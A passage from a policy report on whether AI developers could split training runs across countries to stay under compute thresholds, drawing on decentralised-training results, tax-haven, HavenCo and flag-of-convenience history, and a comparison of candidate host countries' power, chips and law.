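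*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly higher synchronisation time for INTELLECT-1, 8.3 minutes when the most participants were connected, which left its chips computing about 82% of the time. The paper's own run trained a model seven times the size. Its participants trained for 20 minutes and then synchronised in 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. They sent only the most important changes, heavily rounded, and saved the rest for later rounds, which made each message more than 146 times smaller. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did, with about 17 contributing to an average round.

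The finished model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. On a common test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not well controlled, because the data and training recipes differed. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B could draw on nearly three years of improvements in data and methods.

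No larger public run over the internet seems to have followed Covenant-72B. *Agora* (2026) reports on Pluralis-8B, which volunteers and the company Pluralis trained between 14 May and 23 June 2026. It used about a sixteenth as much computing as that run.

The next table compares the three runs with Grok 4, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, and with the threshold in the EU AI Act.

| Run | Parameters | Training FLOP | Distance below Grok 4 | Distance below the EU's 10^25 |
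|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | about 8,000 times | about 170 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 1,000 times | about 21 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 8 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | about 16,000 times | about 320 times |

Grok 4 is no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, so the gap to the newest models is probably several times larger than the table shows.

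Internet runs had been growing faster, by about 20 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculated that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubts that they will, because the main difficulty is finding enough chips. Folding@home, the largest project to date in which volunteers lent their computers for research, studied proteins and at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates from this and the size of the Bitcoin network that today's training networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times. It concludes that they will not reach the frontier this decade.

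Results so far in 2026 give no reason to think this is too pessimistic. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet in 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Covenant-72B falls within that range. If the largest runs had grown 20-fold a year, they would be approaching 10^25 FLOP by now.

None of this is strong evidence about a company with two large datacenters, which would have no trouble finding chips. The best public evidence for that case comes from Google and is small in scale. The longest training run in the Decoupled DiLoCo paper, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, works out at about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The EU threshold is more than 300 times that, and California's is more than 3,000 times. The bandwidth figures follow from arithmetic and are fairly reliable. The quality of a frontier model trained this way is a guess, although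 Google's researchers report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models get larger.

### Reinforcement learning is easier to divide

The steps described so far are part of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computing but little communication. A site needs a fairly recent copy of the weights, and it sends back text.

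To train Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, more than 800 machines produced attempts while others updated the weights. Producing the attempts took about four times as much computing as updating the weights. A developer could therefore keep pre-training at home and send only the later work abroad, and the foreign site would not need to match the one at home.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* identifies reinforcement learning as the development most likely to undermine its conclusion. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the new approach was still poorly understood.

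### What the division costs

Splitting a run wastes some computing even when the links are fast enough. The copies learn slightly different things between synchronisations, and averaging them loses part of what each has learned. Drawing on later experiments with DiLoCo, Epoch AI estimates that eight sites need 1.5 times as much computing as one to get the same result. The loss should be smaller for two sites. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one. The 2023 paper instead found that DiLoCo beat ordinary training, but that result came from one small model and one choice of baseline.

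Compute thresholds count all the operations a developer performs, including wasted ones. Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP split across eight sites produces a model about as good as one trained with 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site. If a threshold counts the whole run, a developer that splits its training therefore reaches it with a weaker model than one that trains at a single site.

Splitting a run also has drawbacks that are harder to quantify. Epoch AI mentions extra points of failure, more complicated scheduling and saving of progress, and different permits and regulations at each location. Each site also needs its own technicians and security staff. A developer that adds a second site abroad needs a second landlord and electricity supplier, a contract for the link between the sites, and lawyers who know the law of both countries.

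Splitting a run between countries also increases the number of governments that can interrupt it. The host can cut the power, inspect the building or stop allowing foreign customers. The state that supplies the chips can withhold replacements, and countries along the cable route have some control over the connection. Decoupled DiLoCo reduces the damage from each interruption, but a developer with sites in four countries should still expect more interruptions than one whose sites are all in Texas.

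Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as they can get enough power for it, and to split their runs only at the largest scales. Companies that do split a run will have ordinary reasons to keep it in one country, because only one set of rules applies and the fibre is easier to arrange. A developer that crosses a border to avoid oversight takes on these difficulties for a legal advantage that is often small, as the previous section showed.

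### Compute structuring

Banks must report large cash transactions, so some customers break a payment into several smaller ones, which is called structuring. Ansari compares this to "compute structuring" in AI, which means dividing a training run so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues describe the form relevant here, in which the parts run at the same time with different cloud providers. They think low-communication training has made this significantly more feasible, but they are unsure whether anyone will try it.

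Splitting a run to stay under a legal threshold works when the threshold applies to only part of the run, such as a single datacenter or a single provider's dealings with a customer. It does not work against a law that counts all the computing used to develop a model, as California's SB 53 does. Lawmakers can close this gap by counting the parts together, and the American rule of November 2026 already adds linked datacenters together for its own purposes.

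They could instead forbid structuring, but then they would have to prove a motive. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) defines structuring as splitting or modifying work "for the purpose of avoiding regulation". Google's trial in four regions plainly had no such purpose. But a company that is short of electricity will build the same sites as one that wants to stay under a threshold, and both will say they needed the power. A threshold on the total requires no proof of motive, because it applies whatever the reason for the split.

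Even with a well-written threshold, someone has to add up the compute used by each part of the run. Seferis and Fist judge that detecting structuring is "probably both feasible and practical", under assumptions they consider realistic about what cloud providers can do. Kryś and colleagues, however, expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information, and they say that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. Sharing information is already hard for competitors in one country, and it is harder when one of them is in a compute haven.

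Rahman's May 2026 modelling suggests that a split training run could exceed legal compute thresholds using only sites too small to require reporting, though it extrapolates from published experiments to much larger scales than anyone has tested.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that fears about split training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough datacenter capacity for a frontier model, even counting all their locations, so a government would have few companies to monitor. They argued that secret construction is unlikely because each site would still be too big to hide and connecting the sites with fibre would require conspicuous building work.

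The point about fibre is now somewhat weaker, because Google's trial ran at speeds that existing connections can provide. The point about ownership holds up better. Low-communication training changes how sites exchange results, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips a run needs. Kryś and colleagues emphasise that the quantity of computing and controls on who can buy the chips still matter. A frontier run split between two countries still takes tens of thousands of chips, and somebody has to sell them, house them and supply the electricity.

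## What tax, data and shipping havens show

Nobody has documented a compute haven in operation, but some countries have spent decades attracting bank deposits, data or ships by regulating them lightly. Their history is evidence about which governments would agree to host part of a split training run and what would make them stop.

### Which countries become tax havens

Tax havens, which attract foreign money with very low taxes and often secrecy, tend to be well governed. *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006) scored the world's countries on governance by averaging measures of political stability, the rule of law, control of corruption and similar qualities. The average country scores about 0, and one standard deviation is 1. The roughly 40 havens on a standard list averaged 0.73, and almost none of them had poor governance.

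Havens are also richer than most countries, and rich countries usually have better governments. Dharmapala and Hines therefore controlled for income, population, region and distance from the main sources of capital, and found that better-governed countries were still more likely to be havens. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, the probability of being a haven rose from 24% with governance at Brazil's level to about 63% at Portugal's.

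Their explanation is that a low tax rate does little to attract investors who don't trust the government. Investment by American companies responded much more strongly to tax differences among well-governed countries than among badly governed ones. A badly governed country therefore has little reason to cut its taxes to attract investment.

Only 8 of the 39 havens with population data had more than a million people. In the theory that Dharmapala and Hines draw on, a small country gains nothing by taxing foreign capital, because investors go elsewhere and local people bear the cost through lower wages and land prices. A country with oil or minerals can charge investors for them, because investors can't get them everywhere. As the theory predicts, havens had much smaller natural resources than other countries.

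Hardly any country changed its haven status over the period, so the study could not observe whether countries became havens after improving their courts. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used the origin of each country's legal system (British, French and so on), which usually predates its tax policy, but legal origins might also affect haven status in other ways. The working paper called the link an "impact", but the published version, Dharmapala and Hines (2009), calls it an "association". A yes-or-no list of havens also misses large countries that behave like havens in some respects. Nussbaum gives the examples of Delaware, where companies incorporate, and South Dakota, where rich families set up trusts.

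### The crackdown of 2009

In August 2009, France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information about suspected tax evaders. Over the following months, someone secretly recorded one of the richest people in France and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager thought it was too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, so he suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) tested whether other depositors reasoned the same way.

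The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had been asking havens to share information since the late 1990s. Dharmapala and Hines report that by 2004, 33 jurisdictions outside the OECD had promised to do so, but most havens still declined to sign treaties. In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least 12. All the havens agreed within five days, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties.

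Johannesen and Zucman used confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which show how much residents of each foreign country held in deposits in 13 havens in every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They could therefore check whether French deposits in Switzerland fell after the treaty, compared with deposits from countries that had not signed one. On average, a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Some of the money belonged to companies that the treaties did not affect. If tax evaders owned about half of it, as the researchers assume, their deposits fell by about 22%.

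Depositors seem to have brought little of this money home. Total deposits in tax havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Each treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that had one. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19.

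Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties. This makes it more likely that the treaties caused the fall in other deposits. The evidence that money moved to other havens is weaker. When the researchers controlled for any other yearly changes in each haven and each depositor's country, they still found the fall but could no longer detect the shift to other havens.

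The treaties were also weak. A tax office had to name a suspect and give good grounds for suspicion before the haven would answer. The United States made only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010 under more than 80 treaties, although one Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Many evaders may have reasonably concluded that they could leave their money where it was. Almost a third of the treaties signed in 2009 were between two havens, which helped both reach the 12 treaties they needed without conceding anything.

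FATCA, a 2010 American law, was harder to satisfy with paperwork. It placed a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States to foreign banks that did not report their American customers. Few large banks could afford to lose those payments, so they reported. About 100 other countries later set up their own system for exchanging account information automatically, which started in 2017 and which the United States has not joined.

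### Grey lists and the global minimum tax

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious gaps in their controls. A listed country pays no fine, but foreign banks and investors may become more cautious about it.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a large and statistically significant fall in the money coming into listed countries. The Maltese news site BusinessNow.mt gives the paper's average estimates as 3% of GDP for foreign direct investment and 2.9% for portfolio investment, such as shares and bonds. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study on the Inter-American Development Bank's website, estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces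 $400 billion a year, that would be $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a quarter. The study also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when the Task Force published its decisions. Companies may pull back earlier, while the Task Force is still evaluating the country, so these figures could be too low.

These studies measure what listing costs a country, but they don't establish that listing reduces money laundering. The cost matters for compute havens because it falls on the whole economy. A government that earned a little from unregulated datacenters and a lot from banking would have good reason to stay off a similar list for AI. No such list exists, although there are proposals to certify countries' AI oversight.

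The global minimum tax makes it less profitable to be a haven. It sets a 15% minimum for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a haven taxes a subsidiary at 5%, the parent company's country can collect the other 10%. If that country does not, others where the group operates can. The haven then gives up revenue without saving the company anything, so it has a reason to collect the full 15% itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15% in 2025.

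The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and others began applying the tax in 2024. But in January 2026, the countries behind it agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the rules that let other countries collect the difference. A haven can still charge those groups its own 15%, but it now has much less reason to. An AI agreement without the United States would have a larger gap, because many of the leading developers are American.

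### HavenCo

The term "data haven" dates from the 1970s. Grimmelmann (2012) explains in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* that countries had begun to regulate databases of personal information within their borders, and some companies responded by shipping their computers and tapes abroad. An association of German detective agencies, for example, decided to move its database to Luxembourg. Many governments then restricted the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy laws. They could enforce these restrictions against the sender at home without the haven's help.

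HavenCo, launched in 2000, was a bolder attempt. Its American founders put servers on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. A former pirate radio broadcaster, Roy Bates, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign state. Customers could keep anything there except a few categories such as spam and child pornography, and their data was supposedly out of reach of any foreign court. The founders predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of its third year.

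HavenCo ended up with about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Space on the platform cost roughly ten times as much as on land. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and then the company providing the service went bankrupt, which took HavenCo offline for two months. Its satellite link carried 128 kilobits a second, about as fast as a good home connection at the time.

Better equipment would not have stopped a judge from ordering a company to produce the files it kept on Sealand, because the company still had offices, managers and bank accounts at home. The gambling sites had to set up companies in ordinary countries to take payments, and then they usually rented servers there too. Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, concluded that "Sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks, etc." Other potential customers didn't need a haven. The Tibetan government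 in exile, a former HavenCo client, later used an internet company in Arkansas.

HavenCo also fell out with its host. In 2002, an entrepreneur wanted to stream films from Sealand, and the Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against them. Later that year the family took over the company. According to Lackey, they broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept computers he had left behind. Bates's son Michael disputes this and says he put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo and got almost nothing back. Lackey could have sued, but a court willing to hear the case would probably have had to rule on whether Sealand was a state, and he expected it to rule that Sealand was not.

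Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much. This convincingly explains how HavenCo ended, but it had lacked customers since well before Sealand took it over. A compute haven would have something more valuable to sell than HavenCo did, because a developer can't rent thousands of advanced chips just anywhere. It would also be a riskier host than Sealand, because it could seize the model along with the machines.

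### Flags of convenience

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country, whose safety and labour laws apply on board. An owner can choose a country with which the ship has no other connection, an arrangement called a flag of convenience. Nussbaum notes that a few small countries, such as Panama and Liberia, register a disproportionate share of the world's large ships. The owners avoid taxes and costly rules, and the countries collect fees. The countries need very few local staff or facilities, and Liberia's registry is run by a company in Virginia.

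Nussbaum sees shipping as a warning about AI, because if the owners of something as large and easy to track as a ship can avoid regulation, software will be even harder to regulate. But a ship can fly Panama's flag without ever going there, whereas a developer that wants to benefit from a country's weak AI law has to put chips in that country or rent chips that are already there.

Ships also have to call at ports, and this limits what a flag can protect them from. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled its oil. Partly in response, European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and a ship with repeated detentions can lose access to the region's ports. They inspect ships more often if the flag has a bad record,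 so a careless registry causes its customers delays and expense. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have two of the largest registries, have spent years on the Paris Memorandum's white list of good performers.

Port inspections do little about ships that avoid strict ports, as many tankers carrying sanctioned oil do. Regulators in Europe and the United States would have similar trouble with the local company from the earlier example, which never sells its model there. A regulator who tests a finished model also can't easily tell where the developer trained it or how many FLOP the training took, whereas a port inspector can find a cracked hull by going aboard.

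### How far the comparison holds

| | Bank deposits | Ship registrations | Sites of a split training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer moves | Money | Legal papers | Weights and training data |
| Time to switch to an existing haven | Days | Days | Hours or days, if chips are free |
| Time to set up a new haven | Time to pass laws and license banks | Time to pass a law and open an office | Years |
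| What the host needs | Banks and courts that customers trust | A registry | Chips, power, buildings and cables |
| Room for more customers | Almost unlimited | Almost unlimited | Limited by the number of chips |
| What outsiders can see | Very little | The ship and its flag | The building, but not the work inside |
| What the host or customer needs from abroad | Access to foreign banks | Access to ports | Chips, and often a market for the model |

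Compute havens look much easier to prevent than tax havens because they are much harder to create. A large datacenter costs billions of dollars, and outsiders can see it going up for years before it trains anything, so a government that is watching has plenty of time to object. The United States also has great influence over the supply chain for the chips.

This advantage mostly disappears once the buildings exist. The 400-billion-parameter model in the previous section takes up 6.4 trillion bits, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry in about 11 minutes. A complete saved copy of a run is several times larger, and the training data may be larger still, but moving them takes hours or days.

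The developer would still have to find free chips. A bank in Singapore can always accept another $160 million, but a data center operator with no free capacity can't host a run that needs 22,000 H100s. When chips are scarce, closing one compute haven may therefore leave the developer waiting, whereas in 2009 the money could move to another haven almost at once.

The danger is greater after a building boom, when operators have empty halls. They have already paid for the buildings and chips, or borrowed to buy them, and the chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. Almost any customer who pays more than the cost of the electricity is therefore worth having. The host government can also collect taxes and fees from a building it didn't pay for. A datacenter with empty halls is much like a ship registry, where each new customer brings in money and costs very little to serve.

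### What carries over to datacenters

Compute havens probably wouldn't be as small as tax havens. A micro-state can hold billions of dollars in deposits, but it would struggle to power tens of thousands of chips. Countries with plenty of spare energy are more likely hosts, and many of them have natural resources that tax havens lack.

Stable law should matter at least as much for compute havens as for tax havens, because a developer has to trust the host with expensive machines and a complete copy of the model. The most attractive compute haven would therefore be a well-run country with reliable courts and a gap in its AI rules. Such a country usually has other industries and a reputation to protect, so foreign governments have more ways to put pressure on it than they had on Sealand.

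Partial agreements are likely to displace training as well as deposits, though more slowly. If Lancieri's clubs of like-minded countries required reports on training runs, developers who wanted to avoid reporting would look for available chips outside the clubs. They might not find enough at first, but their demand would raise the price of those chips and encourage someone to build more.

A decade of persuasion by the OECD produced mostly promises from tax havens, while the G20's threat produced hundreds of treaties within months. The treaties did not achieve much, because the havens could meet the target of 12 treaties without giving up most of their business. FATCA and port inspection worked better because they denied something valuable to any bank that did not report or any ship that was unsafe, whatever its government had signed. Advanced chips could give the United States similar power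 over datacenters, but it would take longer to have an effect, because a datacenter that can't buy new chips can keep training on its old ones for years, while a bank that loses access to dollar payments is in trouble the same day.

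## What a host country must supply, and what it costs

The Californian developer from the earlier example wants a foreign site for 22,000 H100s. The chips alone draw about 15 megawatts, but the site also needs power for the rest of the servers and the cooling, plus a margin for hot days. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* that a site with 100,000 such chips needs about 131 megawatts, so 22,000 need about 29 megawatts. The host must also offer finished datacenter space, chips and permission to import them, international fibre, skilled staff, and laws that investors can rely on.

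### The six inputs

Power has to reach the site and be available at nearly every hour. A country may have spare generating capacity and still take years to connect a datacenter. In parts of the United States the wait for a grid connection is longer than five years, according to Newkirk and colleagues, and buyers of new gas turbines wait four to seven years. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites waits of more than ten years in the United Kingdom. A country that could connect 29 megawatts next year would be offering a faster connection than many rich countries can.

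The power supply doesn't have to be perfect. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that raising a site's uptime from 90% to 99% of hours is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in computing that the site would otherwise lose. For solar-powered sites, raising it further to 99.9% was not worth the cost at any location they examined. Training also strains the grid because each server's draw can swing by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and the servers in a run swing together. These swings would affect a small national grid more than a large one.

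A finished hall already has its cooling, transformers and backup power, and an operator willing to rent it out. If no such hall is available, the developer has to wait for construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from breaking ground to reach a full gigawatt, counting some projected dates. A 29-megawatt hall is a much smaller job, but a country that has never built one may not be any quicker. Hot, dry countries also have to find water. Qu and colleagues estimate that water constraints in West Asia raise the construction cost of sites that generate their own electricity by as much as $1.50 per watt, or $150 million for 100 megawatts.

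Chips are the most expensive input and the one that a foreign government can most easily withhold. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) puts Africa's entire stock at roughly 15,000 GPUs (the H100 is one type of GPU). The Californian developer wants more than that at one site. Kenya has geothermal power and little heat or water stress, and it ranked best of the 15 locations the paper assessed for environmental vulnerability. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 are backing a $1 billion datacenter there. According to the paper, however, the Kenyan approach produces only modest computing capacity.

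Fibre is cheap by comparison. Qu and colleagues find that poor connections, mainly in West Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, add at most about 18 cents per watt, or about $18 million for 100 megawatts. That pays for a link to the nearest network but not for a second undersea cable. A host needs at least two routes that don't share a landing station or a provider, or it risks an outage like HavenCo's. Capacity is less of a worry where the cables exist, because only about half of the undersea capacity companies have laid is in use.

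Staff cost little too. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million to buy and house, and $190,000 a year to run. Electricity makes up $105,000 of the running cost, which leaves $85,000 for wages and everything else. Cheap engineers therefore save a host almost nothing, but it needs enough of them, or visas for foreign ones. Countries with a public supercomputing programme start with an advantage. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* reports that India had built and deployed 18 machines under its national programme by 2023.

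Predictable law is the hardest input to measure. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 datacenters outside the United States, mentions that regulatory delays and weak demand tend to derail projects. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, find that over 90% of the leading firms' projected AI capacity will be in North America, Western Europe and the Asia–Pacific, and they link this to good grids, good fibre and stable policy. They used language models to extract the reasons for siting from company reports, policy documents and news coverage, so the result partly reflects what companies choose to say in public, though it is consistent with where the datacenters are.

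### How little the price of electricity decides

Countries that want datacenters often advertise cheap power. Suppose a host charges 3 cents a kilowatt-hour and the developer would pay 8 cents at home. For a site that draws a steady 100 megawatts, the saving is:

100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $44 million a year

By Epoch AI's 2025 figures, building and equipping a site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. A site with 100 megawatts of server power would cost $4.4 billion, including $3 billion for computing hardware and $1.4 billion for everything else. Cheap electricity saves about 1% of that initial outlay each year.

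Other estimates are similar. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Foxconn, which is not a neutral source because it makes AI servers, expects $47 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. It also expects annual hardware depreciation to be about six times the site's annual power costs.

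The result is similar when costs are counted by year. Epoch AI's more recent model of a large American site spreads the capital cost over the life of the equipment and puts the total at $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $850 million for 100 megawatts. The model assumes power at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71% of capacity and another 14% for cooling and losses. Electricity would then cost about $59 million a year, or 7% of the total, so a developer that got it free from the host would still pay the other 93%.

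Getting power sooner is worth far more. Newkirk and colleagues value an hour on one H100 at $2.40, the market rent. By their sizing, 100 megawatts supports about 76,000 chips, so a year of computing is worth:

76,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 ≈ $1.6 billion

At that rate, opening ten days earlier is worth as much as a year's saving from cheap electricity. The $1.6 billion is a gross figure and assumes the developer has chips it could use elsewhere. A developer that expects the delay can postpone buying chips, and may get better ones for the same money. But even if only a tenth of the $1.6 billion were a true loss, it would be $160 million, nearly four times the saving on power.

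Newkirk and colleagues found that, once they counted the computing lost to delay, off-grid solar panels with batteries were the cheapest option across 85% of the continental United States. In West Texas, the most efficient design they modelled would supply a site at 27 cents a kilowatt-hour, more than three times what the developer in the example pays at home, but such a system takes only about two years to build. The share of the country where solar was cheapest fell to about 55% when they assumed that gas plants could be ready in three years instead of four. The grid was still the cheapest option in East Texas and Georgia, where power costs less than 6 cents a kilowatt-hour and a connection takes three years. The price of electricity therefore matters mainly when a developer is choosing between places that could connect it at about the same time.

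### What changes when the run is split

Splitting a run reduces the power and space each host must supply. The Californian developer's 44,000 chips need about 58 megawatts at one site, 29 at each of two, or 14 at each of four. The 29,000 H100s that could reach California's threshold in 100 days need about 38 megawatts, so four hosts could house them with less than 10 megawatts each, which many more countries could provide.

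At the frontier, growth in training runs soon cancels the relief that splitting gives each host. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train the leading models was doubling every year as of 2025. At that pace, each host's share would need as much power as the whole run once did after one year with two hosts, or after two years with four. Epoch AI also calculated in November 2025 that the largest run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. A tenth of that, 250,000, is two and a half times what the leading datacenters had in mid-2024. Small hosts could therefore help with a run large enough to trigger a safety law, but hardly with one meant to produce a leading model.

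Small sites can also be more expensive to power. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, electricity from a gas plant for a 10- to 20-megawatt site costs 25 to 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, and large plants are much cheaper. But the cost of solar power with batteries barely changes with size.

Splitting the run doesn't reduce some requirements. Every host needs its own chips, its own links to the other sites and its own willing operator, and a country without permission to import chips can't rely on its neighbour's permission. Suppose each of four hosts has an 80% chance of getting permission. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all four get it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the run can go ahead more slowly with only three hosts, the chance that at least three get permission is 82%. But the decisions probably aren't independent, because the same officials in Washington would make all of them, and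 a reason for refusing one host might well apply to the rest.

### How to score a country

One way to compare hosts is by total cost. Qu and colleagues did this for more than 4,000 regions, adding up the costs of power, grid reliability, fibre, water and land, and the extra return that investors demand in risky countries. Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula do best in their model. But the study was about where to put buildings, and its construction costs leave out servers and chips, so a country that can't import advanced chips could still do very well in such a model.

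A simple scoring exercise has the same problem if it adds everything up. The exercise gives each input a score from 0, if the country can't supply it, to 10, if a developer could have it at once. A weighted sum multiplies each score by the input's importance and adds the results. Another method uses the lowest score as the country's result. The two methods can be compared using two invented countries. The hydropower country has large rivers and good engineers, but the United States has refused it licences for advanced chips. The port country has middling scores for every input.

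| Input | Weight | Hydropower country | Port country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm power and grid connection | 25% | 10 | 6 |
| Datacenter space, cooling and a willing operator | 15% | 9 | 6 |
| Chips and permission to import them | 25% | 1 | 6 |
| International fibre | 15% | 8 | 6 |
| Skilled staff | 10% | 8 | 6 |
| Predictable law | 10% | 8 | 5 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **6.9** | **5.9** |
| **Weakest input** | | **1** | **5** |

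The hydropower country has the highest weighted sum, but it ranks far behind when countries are compared by their weakest input. A developer that relied on the sum would have an excellent building but almost no equipment to put in it.

A sum always lets a strength in one input make up for the lack of another, whatever the weights. If chips counted for more than 37.5% of the total, with the other weights reduced in proportion, the port country would win on the sum as well, but a country with plenty of chips and no usable fibre would then score far too high.

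Letting a strong input offset a weak one is reasonable for some inputs. A country with a poor grid can buy solar panels and batteries, and a country without engineers can hire them abroad. But neither cheap hydropower nor a large budget can replace a chip licence that the supplier's government has refused. Smugglers can get some chips in despite a refusal, which is why the hydropower country scores 1 and not 0. The weakest-input rule therefore suits licences. However, it lets a single mistaken score decide the result, so a low score for power or staff is worth rechecking, since it may only mean extra expense.

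### Lax rules and safe investments

The table has no row for light regulation because a lack of AI rules doesn't show whether a country would be a good host. A competent government may have decided against such rules, or the government may fail to regulate much of anything. In the second case, the developer may also face slow or corrupt courts, electricity tariffs that change by decree, and officials who can ban an industry overnight, as happened to some crypto miners.

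These risks are expensive because investors must put in so much of the money at the start. On an investment of $4.4 billion, each extra percentage point of return that investors demand costs $44 million in the first year, which cancels all the savings from the cheap electricity. Some places are too risky for any realistic return to justify the investment. Qu and colleagues excluded locations where the cost of capital was higher than the expected profit, mainly in parts of North Africa, southern Latin America, West Asia and Eastern Europe.

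A short equipment life would hurt the investment even more. Epoch AI calculates that if the computing equipment lasted only three years, the annual cost of a one-gigawatt site would rise from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion. For a 100-megawatt site, the proportional increase would be $450 million a year, ten times what the cheap power saves. An investor who expects the host to seize the chips after three years faces roughly this added cost. A ban on operating the site would cost less, provided the owner could ship the chips somewhere else allowed to receive them.

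A developer can rent instead of building, but then the operator bears the risk and will charge for it. The host could also promise a fixed tariff and no new restrictions for ten years. That promise is only as reliable as the courts that would enforce it, so the countries that most need to offer it will struggle to make it credible. Even a well-run country with no AI law gives only limited assurance, since its parliament could pass one next year.

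An assessment of potential hosts should therefore score the absence of AI rules and the predictability of the law separately. Countries that score well on both will be rarer than well-run tax havens, because a host also needs the chips.

A developer with something to hide would probably prefer a locally owned datacenter, but may also struggle to find one. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* describes a trade-off between getting high-performance AI datacenters and limiting exposure to foreign governments' claims, and suggests that countries without a good record of building their own may do best to work with foreign operators. A haven that did this would get its datacenters from companies whose own governments might ask what goes on inside them.

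## Candidate host countries compared

Abu Dhabi, Johor and Asunción offer a developer very different options for a foreign site. The twelve countries compared here are two rich Gulf states, five large datacenter markets in Asia and Latin America, three countries better known for energy than for computing, and Norway and Iceland, which are included as well-regulated comparisons.

The evidence on capacity is uneven. The October 2023 survey by Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted "cloud regions" (groups of linked datacenters) and recorded which of them rented out Nvidia's AI chips. For later years, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more, and *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), a personal blog post, counts machines in the TOP500 ranking. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI datacenters, most of them American. The licence column is based on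 the country groups in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* and the summary of the November 2026 rule in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

| Country | Cloud regions, October 2023 (with AI chips) | Later evidence of capacity | Sea cables | Country licence for advanced American chips, December 2026 | AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 3 (0) | 5 GW announced; 5 supercomputers | Yes | Yes, except for approved recipients | None known |
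| Saudi Arabia | 2 (1) | 3.5 GW announced; 7 supercomputers | Yes | Yes, approval presumed | None known |
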